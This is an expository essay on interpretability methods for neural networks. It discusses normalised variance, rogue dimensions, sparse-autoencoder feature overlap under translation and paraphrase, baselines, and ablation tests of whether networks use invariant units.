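I'll call this ratio the relative change. It is 0.105 in the example, with or without the constant unit. For vectors of equal length, 1 minus the cosine is proportional to the squared distance, so the relative change compares variation within a word with variation between words, much as NV does. If self-similarity is 0.95 and B is 0.99, the relative change is 5.

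### A few units behind the similarity

In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) traced the high similarity of random words to a few units. Cosine similarity is a sum with one term per unit, so they could calculate how much each unit contributed. In the last layer of GPT-2, three of the 768 units contributed 97% of the average similarity. In two layers of another model, XLNet, a single unit contributed more than 99%. They call such units rogue dimensions. One in XLNet's last layer had a mean of 180, while the other units averaged about −0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.77.

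A rogue unit that is nearly constant, like the massive activations described earlier, adds about the same amount to every similarity. But many rogue units vary a lot, and these largely determine which words look alike. When Timkey and van Schijndel removed one unit from XLNet's last layer, the new similarities explained only 2.8% of the variance in the old ones. Subtracting B can't correct this, because B is one number for the whole layer. The researchers repeated Ethayarajh's analyses with and without the rogue units and found the results "extremely sensitive" to them.

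They also tested several corrections by comparing the models' similarities with human ratings of word pairs. Subtracting the average vector from every word's vector helped in most models, but not in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the rogue units vary most. The most successful correction was to standardise each unit:

$$z = \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma},$$

where μ and σ are the unit's mean and standard deviation over all the words in a corpus. After this correction, the last layers agreed with the human ratings about as well as the middle layers did, so their apparent decline had come from the measure.

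Standardising each unit is close to computing its NV, because the variance of z across one word's contexts is the unit's original variance across those contexts divided by its variance across all words. Standardising therefore needs the same floor on the variance as NV.

The problem persists in newer models. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) removed the dominant units from nineteen text encoders and concluded that these units cause the difference in performance between cosine similarity and rank-based measures, which limit the influence of a few large values.

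### Features shared between translations

Much recent work examines features, the units of sparse autoencoders, instead of the model's own units. Most features are inactive on any given text, so a natural question is which ones are active on both a text and its translation.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic studied this in Claude 3.5 Haiku, using features from a relative of the sparse autoencoder. They asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features they had grouped as multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts. That count alone is weak evidence, because it would also include features that are active on any prompt. Their interventions are more convincing. When they suppressed the features for opposites and switched on synonym features taken from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym in the appropriate language each time.

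For a broader measurement, they used paragraphs on many topics, with French and Chinese translations by Claude, and recorded every feature that was active anywhere in a paragraph. For each paragraph, pair of languages and layer, they calculated the overlap (Jaccard similarity), which is the number of features active in both versions divided by the number active in at least one. As a baseline, they computed the same overlap for unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages.

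An invented example shows why both parts of that baseline matter. Suppose an English paragraph activates 100 features, of which 40 are active on all text, 20 respond to English and 40 respond to the content. Its French translation activates the same 40 general features, 20 that respond to French and 40 that respond to the content. Ten of those content features were also active on the English paragraph.

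| Pair of paragraphs | Shared features | Features active in either | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| English and its French translation | 50 | 150 | 0.33 |
| English and unrelated French | 40 | 160 | 0.25 |
| English and unrelated English | 60 | 140 | 0.43 |

A third of the active features are shared between the languages, but four-fifths of those are active on everything. Without a baseline, we might conclude that the whole third represents shared meaning. A baseline of unrelated English paragraphs would cause the opposite mistake, because the features for English would make an unrelated text look more similar than the translation. Using the same two languages for the baseline is equivalent to staying within a column of the response table when computing SV.

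The Anthropic researchers compared the overlap with their baseline and found that features near the beginning and end of the model were mostly specific to one language, while the middle layers shared more features between translations. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more than a smaller model did, especially between Chinese and the other two languages, which use a different script. Raw overlap alone couldn't support either conclusion, because a layer or model with more general features would have higher overlap even if it shared no meaning between languages.

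General features can push the overlap close to its maximum. In *Post-Hoc Sparse Coding of Latent Communication Between Vision-Language Model Agents* (2026), only 50 of an autoencoder's 4,096 features ever activated. The feature sets for two different tasks, each combined from many messages, had an average overlap of 0.906. If every task activated a random 95% of the 50 features, the average overlap would be about 0.905, so the high value may not reflect any shared meaning. The paper warns of this and recommends comparing the results with random sets of the same size.

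*Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (2025) compared the 20 most useful features for a text classifier in several languages. The lists for two languages often shared 6% to 26% of their features. This is far less than the complete overlap of a list with itself, but more than chance, since two random lists from a dictionary of 16,000 features would almost never share even one. A better baseline would be the overlap between lists for two unrelated classification tasks, because some features may be useful for almost any task.

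*Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) identified 503 features in Llama 3.2 1B that several languages share. Suppressing the features common to all fifteen languages in the study worsened the model's predictions by similar amounts in each language. We would expect this result whether the features represented shared concepts or were active on all text. Testing them on unrelated texts in the same languages would help distinguish these explanations.

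*Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) looked for features that respond to only one language. It used the same sentences in ten languages, so differences in topic can't explain its results. If the texts had been unrelated, a feature for Paris might have looked like a feature for French. The study also compared its best features with a random feature. This comparison shows that the best features are unusually specific to a language, but it doesn't show how much their activation varies between sentences in that language.

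### Features under paraphrase

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, collected 15 short texts that activated a feature, had a language model write ten similar ones, and measured the share of new texts that activated it, which they call the feature's sensitivity. Among the 1,347 tested features that seemed easy to interpret in a large autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B, 82 responded to at most half of the new texts and 23 to at most a fifth. The new texts didn't seem to be the problem, since human raters judged 79% of those that failed to activate a feature to be indistinguishable from its real examples, close to the 83% for other real examples.

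The sensitivity score includes no comparison with unrelated text. Low scores are still reliable in this respect, because a tendency to fire on everything could only raise them. High scores are more ambiguous, since a feature that is active on every text would score 1. Tian and colleagues found almost no correlation between sensitivity and how often a feature fires (−0.06), so features that fire on most texts probably don't account for most of the high scores. They also generated texts for other, randomly chosen features as a check on the human raters. Running each feature on texts like these would provide the missing baseline with little extra work.

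In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested how paraphrasing a text affects autoencoders that keep only the k highest-scoring features for each input. They had GPT-4o rewrite texts, checked the rewrites by hand, and measured the share of active features that stayed active. In an autoencoder for GPT-2 with 12,288 features and k = 128, this share was 0.956 for common features, which are active on at least half of inputs, and 0.585 for rare ones, which are active on 0.5% to 5%. Features just above the cutoff dropped out 94% of the time, compared with 0.6% for those furthest above it. A feature can therefore drop out because another feature's score rose slightly above its own, even if the model's representation of the text hardly changed.

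They then changed the training to keep active features above their competitors after a paraphrase. On new texts, the survival of rare features rose from 0.467 to 0.555. They also ran a check on rare features using paraphrases of unrelated texts. The last column below, which isn't from the paper, applies the relative change to their figures.

| Training | Active on a paraphrase of the same text | Active on a paraphrase of another text | Difference | Relative change |
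|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.690 | 0.452 | 0.238 | 0.57 |
| Changed | 0.755 | 0.507 | 0.248 | 0.50 |

The new training made features more active on unrelated texts as well as on paraphrases, so the difference between the two barely moved, as Huang and colleagues note. Without the unrelated texts, the training would seem to make features clearly more robust to paraphrase. The relative change improves a little more, but I wouldn't rely on it because the survival rates have standard errors of up to 0.028. The researchers also report an audit in which false positives on unrelated text stayed low, which is hard to reconcile with a rate of 0.507.

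The baseline of 0.452 is surprisingly high for features that are active on at most 5% of inputs. This is probably because the researchers estimated frequency from single tokens but measured survival on the average of all the token vectors in a text, where different features may exceed the cutoff. A feature's general frequency therefore can't replace a baseline measured in the same way as the paraphrases.

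In *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, Mei and Ma (2026) looked for features that change when the request stays the same. They altered 1,000 prompts by adding irrelevant context, adding a formatting wrapper, or making small edits to words and punctuation, and measured the features in 27 autoencoders. In all 27, context and wrappers caused larger recurring changes than small edits. This result doesn't need a baseline of unrelated prompts, because it compares one kind of change with another.

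To check that the changes were consistent, Mei and Ma selected features on one set of altered prompts and tested them on another. The selected features moved in the expected direction 95% of the time, compared with 76% for features chosen at random from the same pool of strongly changing features. But neither comparison shows whether adding an irrelevant sentence changes a feature more or less than replacing the whole request. Without that baseline, a large change could mean only that the feature has large activations.

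A classification task can also serve as a baseline. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) examined features that indicate whether a question is answerable. Five versions of the prompt template made little difference to these features, which would also be true of constant features. However, single features could separate answerable from unanswerable questions with more than 80% accuracy in each dataset, while a constant feature would get only 50% on a balanced set.

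### Features that are almost always on or almost always off

How much a baseline matters depends on how often a feature is active. The table shows the scores a feature would get by chance if its state on one text were independent of its state on another, as with two unrelated texts. The last column gives the overlap between two texts if every feature were active equally often.

| Share of texts that activate the feature | Same state on both texts | Still active on the second text, if active on the first | Overlap |
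|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 98% | 1% | 0.5% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 33% |
| 99% | 98% | 99% | 98% |

A feature that is active on 99% of texts gets nearly perfect scores on all three measures. A feature that is active on 1% looks just as stable on the measure that counts how often its state stays the same, because it is inactive both times on nearly all texts. Dead neurons cause the same problem for TV. The other two measures exclude texts on which the feature is inactive both times, so a rare feature can't score well just by being inactive.

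NV handles both extremes. Give a feature the value 1 when it is active and 0 when it isn't, and fill a response table with two columns, one for the texts and one for their paraphrases. The variance of a row is 1/2 if the feature's state changes and 0 if it doesn't, so TV is half the share of texts on which it changes. If the feature is active on a share p of the texts in each column, SV is about p(1 − p), which is half the share of unrelated pairs on which its state differs. If an active feature survives a paraphrase with probability S, then

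$$\mathrm{NV} \approx \frac{2p(1-S)/2}{p(1-p)} = \frac{1-S}{1-p}.$$

This is the relative change again, with p as the baseline. A common feature with a survival rate of 0.956 has an NV of 0.09 if active on half of all texts, but 0.88 if active on 95%. A rare feature that is active on 2% of texts and survives 60% of paraphrases has an NV of 0.41, so it tracks meaning better than the common feature with the NV of 0.88.

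As with images, the harder problem for very rare features is finding enough inputs that activate them. Researchers can search a large corpus for such texts, as Tian and colleagues did, but they should draw the unrelated texts at random. If the unrelated texts also came from the search, they would all activate the feature, and the baseline would be 1.

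## What can a low normalised variance still fail to show?

Suppose a unit has a TV of 0.1 and an SV of 10, measured on well-chosen samples and transformations. Its NV is 0.01, so it is neither dead nor always on, and some difference between samples survives the transformations. But the response table contains only the unit's activations, so we can't tell from it what the difference is or whether the rest of the network uses it.

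### A unit that measures brightness

If a unit's activation is the mean brightness of a square image, rotating the image by 90 degrees doesn't change the activation, because the pixels move but keep their values. TV is therefore 0. Photographs differ in mean brightness, so SV is positive and NV is 0. But the unit gives the same activation for a photograph of a dog and a photograph of a wall with the same mean brightness.

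Invariant units like this are easy to make. *Neural Logic, Invariance, and the Retina* (2026) gives the recipe in a discussion of Pitts and McCulloch, who asked in 1947 how a network of nerve cells could respond to a shape wherever it appears. Take any feature φ and average it over a group G of transformations:

$$\Phi_G(x) = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g \in G}\varphi(g(x)).$$

A group is a set of reversible transformations in which applying any two in sequence gives a member of the set, such as the four rotations by multiples of 90 degrees. If someone first rotates the image by h, the sum runs over "h, then g" instead of g. Those are the same four rotations in a different order, so the average doesn't change.

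The feature can be anything, such as the brightness of the top-left pixel. Each corner of the image is at the top left in one of the four rotations, so the average is the mean brightness of the four corner pixels. This unit also has an NV of 0, although its output depends on only four pixels.

Trained networks contain invariant units that have little to do with objects. In *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks*, Cadena, Weis and colleagues (2018) searched for sets of images that all activate a unit strongly but differ from one another as much as possible. Some units in the early layers of VGG-19, an image classifier, had near-perfect phase invariance, meaning they respond to a striped pattern wherever its stripes fall. Others tolerated small, smooth distortions.

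To find out what a unit responds to, a researcher has to name a property and test for it. Madan and colleagues' selectivity score compares a unit's mean activation for its preferred class with its mean activation for all other classes. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) uses the same formula for its class selectivity index, and warns that a unit with a little information about every class would score low.

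A high score can also be misleading. If photographs of polar bears have a mean brightness of 0.8 and all others average 0.5, the brightness unit scores 0.23 and looks like a weak detector of polar bears. Comparing polar bears with empty snowfields of the same brightness would correct this mistake.

Singh and Krishna (2026), in *Interpreting Speckle Effects Through Neuron Interventions*, used matched images of this kind to study SARMAE, a model that fills in the hidden parts of satellite radar images. These images contain speckle, a grainy noise that multiplies the true brightness of each spot. They found 38 neurons that responded more strongly to speckle than to the most similar other pattern they tried. They then rearranged the pixel values of a speckled image to follow the layout of a different pattern. When the grain was fine, 37 of the 38 neurons responded more strongly to both the speckled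 and the rearranged images than to images with differently shaped distributions of values. The neurons were therefore responding mostly to which values occurred and much less to where they occurred. Any unit that depended only on which values occur would be invariant to 90-degree rotation, just like the brightness unit.

A language model that accepts images can help find a candidate property. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) uses GPT-5.4 to judge whether a single visual feature explains the images that most activate a neuron. A texture counts as a single feature under the instructions, so the brightness unit might well pass. A researcher would still need the matched images to rule out simpler explanations.

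### One image in a hundred

A unit can get a perfect NV from its responses in a single row of the response table, as did the unit that responded to one sample in 1,000. In a smaller example, a unit outputs 10 for one image in 100, under every transformation, and 0 for the other 99. Its SV is 1 and its TV is 0, so its NV is 0.

This is a realistic case. Zaidi, Boix and colleagues (2020), in *Is Robustness To Transformations Driven by Invariant Neural Representations?*, counted how many images activate each neuron in two classifiers, one for faces and one for everyday objects. They called a neuron active if it reached 10% of its maximum in the face network, or 5% in the object network. Most neurons were active for between 1% and 20% of the images. With 100 samples, a neuron at the bottom of that range would be active in about one row.

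Resampling reveals the problem only if the software handles undefined values properly. A bootstrap draw from the 100 rows misses the crucial image 37% of the time, which makes NV 0/0. In all other draws, NV is exactly 0. A program that discards the undefined values reports a confidence interval from 0 to 0, which looks like perfect precision. Under Quiroga and colleagues' rule that 0/0 counts as 1, the interval runs from 0 to 1. Reporting the share of undefined draws avoids both results.

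Each row's share of SV is also easy to calculate. In every column here, the squared differences from the mean add up to 99, and the active image contributes 98.01 of that. If one row contributes more than half of a unit's SV, someone should look at that row's image.

The remedy is to find more images that activate the unit. If the unit were stable for only half of these images, a test with one of them would miss the instability half the time, but a test with five would miss it only about 3% of the time. If one image in 100 activates the unit, another 1,000 images should supply about ten that do. Zaidi and colleagues averaged each neuron's invariance score over only the images that activated it, so the number of those images shows how much evidence there is for the score.

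### Does the network use the unit?

A low NV does not show that the network uses the unit. A unit's activations depend on its incoming weights and the layers below, so setting all its outgoing weights to zero would leave its response table and NV unchanged, even though the unit could no longer affect anything. To find out whether the network uses a unit, researchers have to change its activation, run the rest of the network as usual and measure the effect on the output. They call this ablation when they set the activation to zero or to its average.

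Setting a unit to zero, rather than to its average, also removes any constant that later layers rely on, so the choice matters, as it did for massive activations.

Zaidi and colleagues silenced different neurons for each image. Silencing the inactive neurons, 80% to 90% of the total, reduced accuracy by less than 1%, while silencing the active ones left accuracy very low. This supports their decision to ignore stable but inactive neurons. It doesn't isolate the effect of invariance, because the active neurons varied in how invariant they were.

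They also looked for a link between invariance and performance by training networks on data in which only some categories were shown transformed. As the number of those categories grew, the neurons became more invariant and the networks got better at recognising transformed images from the remaining categories. Cooper and colleagues found a similar correlation for objects in new orientations. But neither study removed the most invariant neurons to see whether the improvement disappeared.

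The evidence is mixed on whether variation between samples predicts which units matter. *Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph* (2026) switched off fewer than 30 neurons in a language model, about 0.006% of the total. When these were the neurons whose output differed most in size between questions from one benchmark and random inputs, average accuracy on six benchmarks fell by 17.8 percentage points, to 42.8%. It fell by only 0.3 points when they were neurons with a large average output, and by 0.1 when they were chosen at random. This favours measuring differences between inputs, as SV does. However, switching off the first group lowered accuracy on all six benchmarks, and most on one that wasn't used to choose the neurons. Those neurons evidently do something more general than handle one kind of question, and the test doesn't show what.

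*Shannon observables* (2025) is less encouraging. It removed single neurons from small networks for handwritten digits and compared the loss of accuracy with several measures, including the standard deviation of the neuron's activations (roughly the square root of SV on untransformed images). Only the paper's own measure correlated significantly with the loss in all three hidden layers tested. But with 50 removals per layer, a weak correlation would have been hard to detect.

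Singh and Krishna made the most direct comparison between what neurons respond to and what the network needs. Speckle plays the part of the transformation in their experiment, and the scene is the sample. They ran the model on a clean image and on a speckled version, then copied chosen neurons' activations from the clean run into the speckled one. If r is the correlation between the reconstructed pixels and the true scene, the share of the damage that this repairs is

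$$\frac{r_{\text{repaired}} - r_{\text{speckled}}}{r_{\text{clean}} - r_{\text{speckled}}}.$$

Of the 38 neurons that responded to speckle, 36 still responded to it when part of the image was hidden. Repairing those 36 made the reconstruction slightly worse, with a share of −2.5%. The researchers also chose 64 other neurons in the model's first feed-forward block by estimating how much each neuron's change under speckle affected the reconstruction. Repairing these gave a share of 44.1% on new scenes. Repairing the 64 neurons that speckle changed most gave 29.1%, and repairing three random sets gave between 0.2% and 5.1%.

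They then copied in clean activations from a different scene, adjusting the size of the edits to match. Activations from the correct scene repaired 44.4% of the damage, while those from the wrong scene made things worse by 20.2%. The same test is useful for an invariant unit. Replacing its activation with one from a rotated copy of the same image should change nothing, but using one from another image should harm the output if the network uses the unit's information about the sample.

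### When removing a unit seems to do nothing

Several earlier studies tested whether selective units matter more than others. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018) reports that the paper that introduced the class selectivity index found little relationship between a unit's selectivity and the damage caused by removing it. *Deleting object selective units in a fully-connected layer of deep convolutional networks* (2020) even found that deleting selective units slightly improved performance.

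Overall accuracy can hide damage to a single class. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) removed a unit that responded to beds from a network that recognises 365 kinds of place. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but the network became much worse at recognising places with beds. If all the classes are equally common, even a drop from 100% to 0% accuracy on one class lowers overall accuracy by just 0.27 percentage points. *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) found similarly targeted damage in an audio model after removing 26 neurons specific to classical music and jazz, while removing random neurons had smaller and more scattered effects. The samples that activate a unit with low normalised variance are therefore the place to look for damage from removing it.

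Duplicate units can hide damage too. Suppose two units always have the same activation and the next layer uses whichever is larger. Removing either one changes nothing, but removing both destroys the information. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) found pairs of units in a small digit classifier where removing both did more harm than the two separate removals added together.

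If Δ is the effect of removing a set of units, the extra effect of removing units i and j together is

$$I(i,j) = \Delta(\{i,j\}) - \Delta(\{i\}) - \Delta(\{j\}).$$

For the duplicate units, both single effects are zero and I equals the whole loss. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) measures all 4,096 subsets of 12 candidate neurons. Six of the candidates have the strongest measured effects, and the other six are chosen using an estimate that takes less computation, so that neurons that look weak alone can still be included. Researchers have to limit the candidates because even the small network of 25,098 units has about 315 million pairs.

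Removal also shows only that the trained network depends on a property, not that it needed to learn it, as *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) points out. Testing whether it needed to requires discouraging the property during training. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) reports that Leavitt and Morcos did this for class selectivity and found that networks could largely do without it. The same experiment with a penalty on low NV would show whether networks need invariant units.

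### Information spread over several units

Even a layer made up entirely of units with a low NV may keep a precise record of the transformation. Take two units with activations

$$u_1 = s + 0.1r, \qquad u_2 = s - 0.1r,$$

where s depends only on the sample, r depends only on the angle of rotation, and both have a variance of 1. Each unit has a TV of 0.01 and an SV of 1, so both have an excellent NV of 0.01. But u₁ − u₂ is 0.2r. The next layer can subtract one unit from the other, multiply by 5 and recover r exactly. A researcher can check for this by fitting a linear model that predicts the angle from all the layer's units at once.

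Lin and colleagues object to both the firing-rate ratio and NV because researchers usually average these scores over a layer's units. Averaging implicitly treats the units as independent, but networks often store information in combinations of units. Lin and colleagues' alternative, SEIS, gives a layer separate scores for equivariance and invariance.

They run a batch of images and its transformed copy through the network. For each version, they arrange the layer's activations in a matrix with one row for each position in the grid and one column for each combination of image and feature map. After discarding minor variation, they use canonical correlation analysis. This method finds weights w for the positions in the original matrix and weights v for those in the transformed matrix, such that the two weighted sums correlate as strongly as possible. It then finds further pairs of weights that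 capture what the earlier ones left out. With r pairs and correlations ρ₁, …, ρᵣ, the scores are

$$S_{\text{equiv}} = \frac{1}{r}\sum_{i=1}^{r}|\rho_i|, \qquad S_{\text{inv}} = \frac{1}{r}\sum_{i=1}^{r}\rho_i\,|\cos(w_i, v_i)|.$$

Suppose a feature map marks the position of a dog's head, and mirroring the photograph moves the mark from a cell on the left to one on the right. The left cell in the original then corresponds perfectly to the right cell in the mirrored version, so ρ is 1. But the weights that select those two cells don't overlap, so their cosine is 0, and the pair adds to equivariance but not to invariance.

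(The printed formula compares the weights after a step that gives each matrix its own coordinates, so a mirrored map could still score 1 for invariance. Lin and colleagues presumably convert the weights back to grid positions first, since the score behaved as intended in their tests.)

SEIS was validated by shifting, scaling and rotating a layer's activations directly. Equivariance stayed above 0.85 and invariance dropped sharply. Both scores were close to 1 when the activations were left unchanged, and close to 0 for a random baseline. This baseline rules out chance correlations between large matrices, but it doesn't rule out insensitivity. A layer could have two feature maps, one always 0 everywhere and the other always 7. The columns of the matrix would differ from each other but be identical before and after the transformation, so both scores would be 1 even though the layer ignores its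 input. Computing SEIS for pairs of unrelated images would expose this, because those scores would also be 1.

SEIS combines positions but not feature maps. When rotation moves a response from one map to another, as in the equivariant groups that Bruintjes and colleagues describe, SEIS would treat much of the information as lost.

Lin and colleagues used slight rotations, shifts and changes of size to apply SEIS to a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Invariance rose from about 0.11 in the shallow layers to 0.34 in the deepest, while equivariance fell from about 0.95. A second experiment showed that a layer can gain both at once, since training on transformed images raised the deepest layer's invariance from 0.28 to 0.41 and its equivariance from 0.45 to 0.62. Lin and colleagues don't explain why the deepest layer's invariance was 0.34 in the first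 experiment but 0.28 in the second when training used no transformed images. That gap is nearly half the reported gain in invariance, so repeated training runs would make the result more convincing. Some of the rise in invariance with depth may also come from the deeper layers' coarser grids, because a shift of at most 1.6 pixels moves a pattern by a smaller fraction of a large cell.

A layer score can't replace scores for single units. A layer invariance of 0.34 could come from a few very invariant features or from slight invariance in all of them, and you can't use it to choose which unit to remove in an ablation test. Quiroga and colleagues designed their measures to work for individual activations as well as for layers and whole networks. The objection about combinations applies mainly to averaging unit scores to describe a layer.

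### Units that encode the transformation

A unit with a high NV can also be useful. For example, a unit might output 0, 1, 2 or 3 when an upright photograph has been turned by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, whatever the photograph shows. Its TV is 1.67, its SV is 0 and its NV is infinite, but another part of the network could use its output to turn the image upright. In 1947, Pitts and McCulloch proposed a mechanism of this kind, which uses feedback to bring the network's input towards a standard form. Such a mechanism needs a signal of how far the image is from that form, which an invariant unit can't provide.

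Ablation can again test whether the network uses such a unit. *Selectivity considered harmful* cites experiments by Ukita (2018) in which removing units highly selective for orientation harmed image classification more than removing less selective ones. By contrast, the neurons that responded to speckle contributed little to the repair. When Singh and Krishna held them at their speckled values while repairing the other 64 neurons, 96.5% of the improvement remained.

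Networks can also learn to use a transformation in ways their designers didn't intend. When Zaidi and colleagues included transformed images from only a few categories in a network's training, it recognised those categories with nearly 100% accuracy. It seems to have treated the transformation as a clue, because it mostly mistook transformed images from other categories for members of those few. For instance, if only one person's photographs are blurred in training, a unit that detects blur will reliably identify that person in those photographs, but it will also respond to blurred photographs of anyone else.
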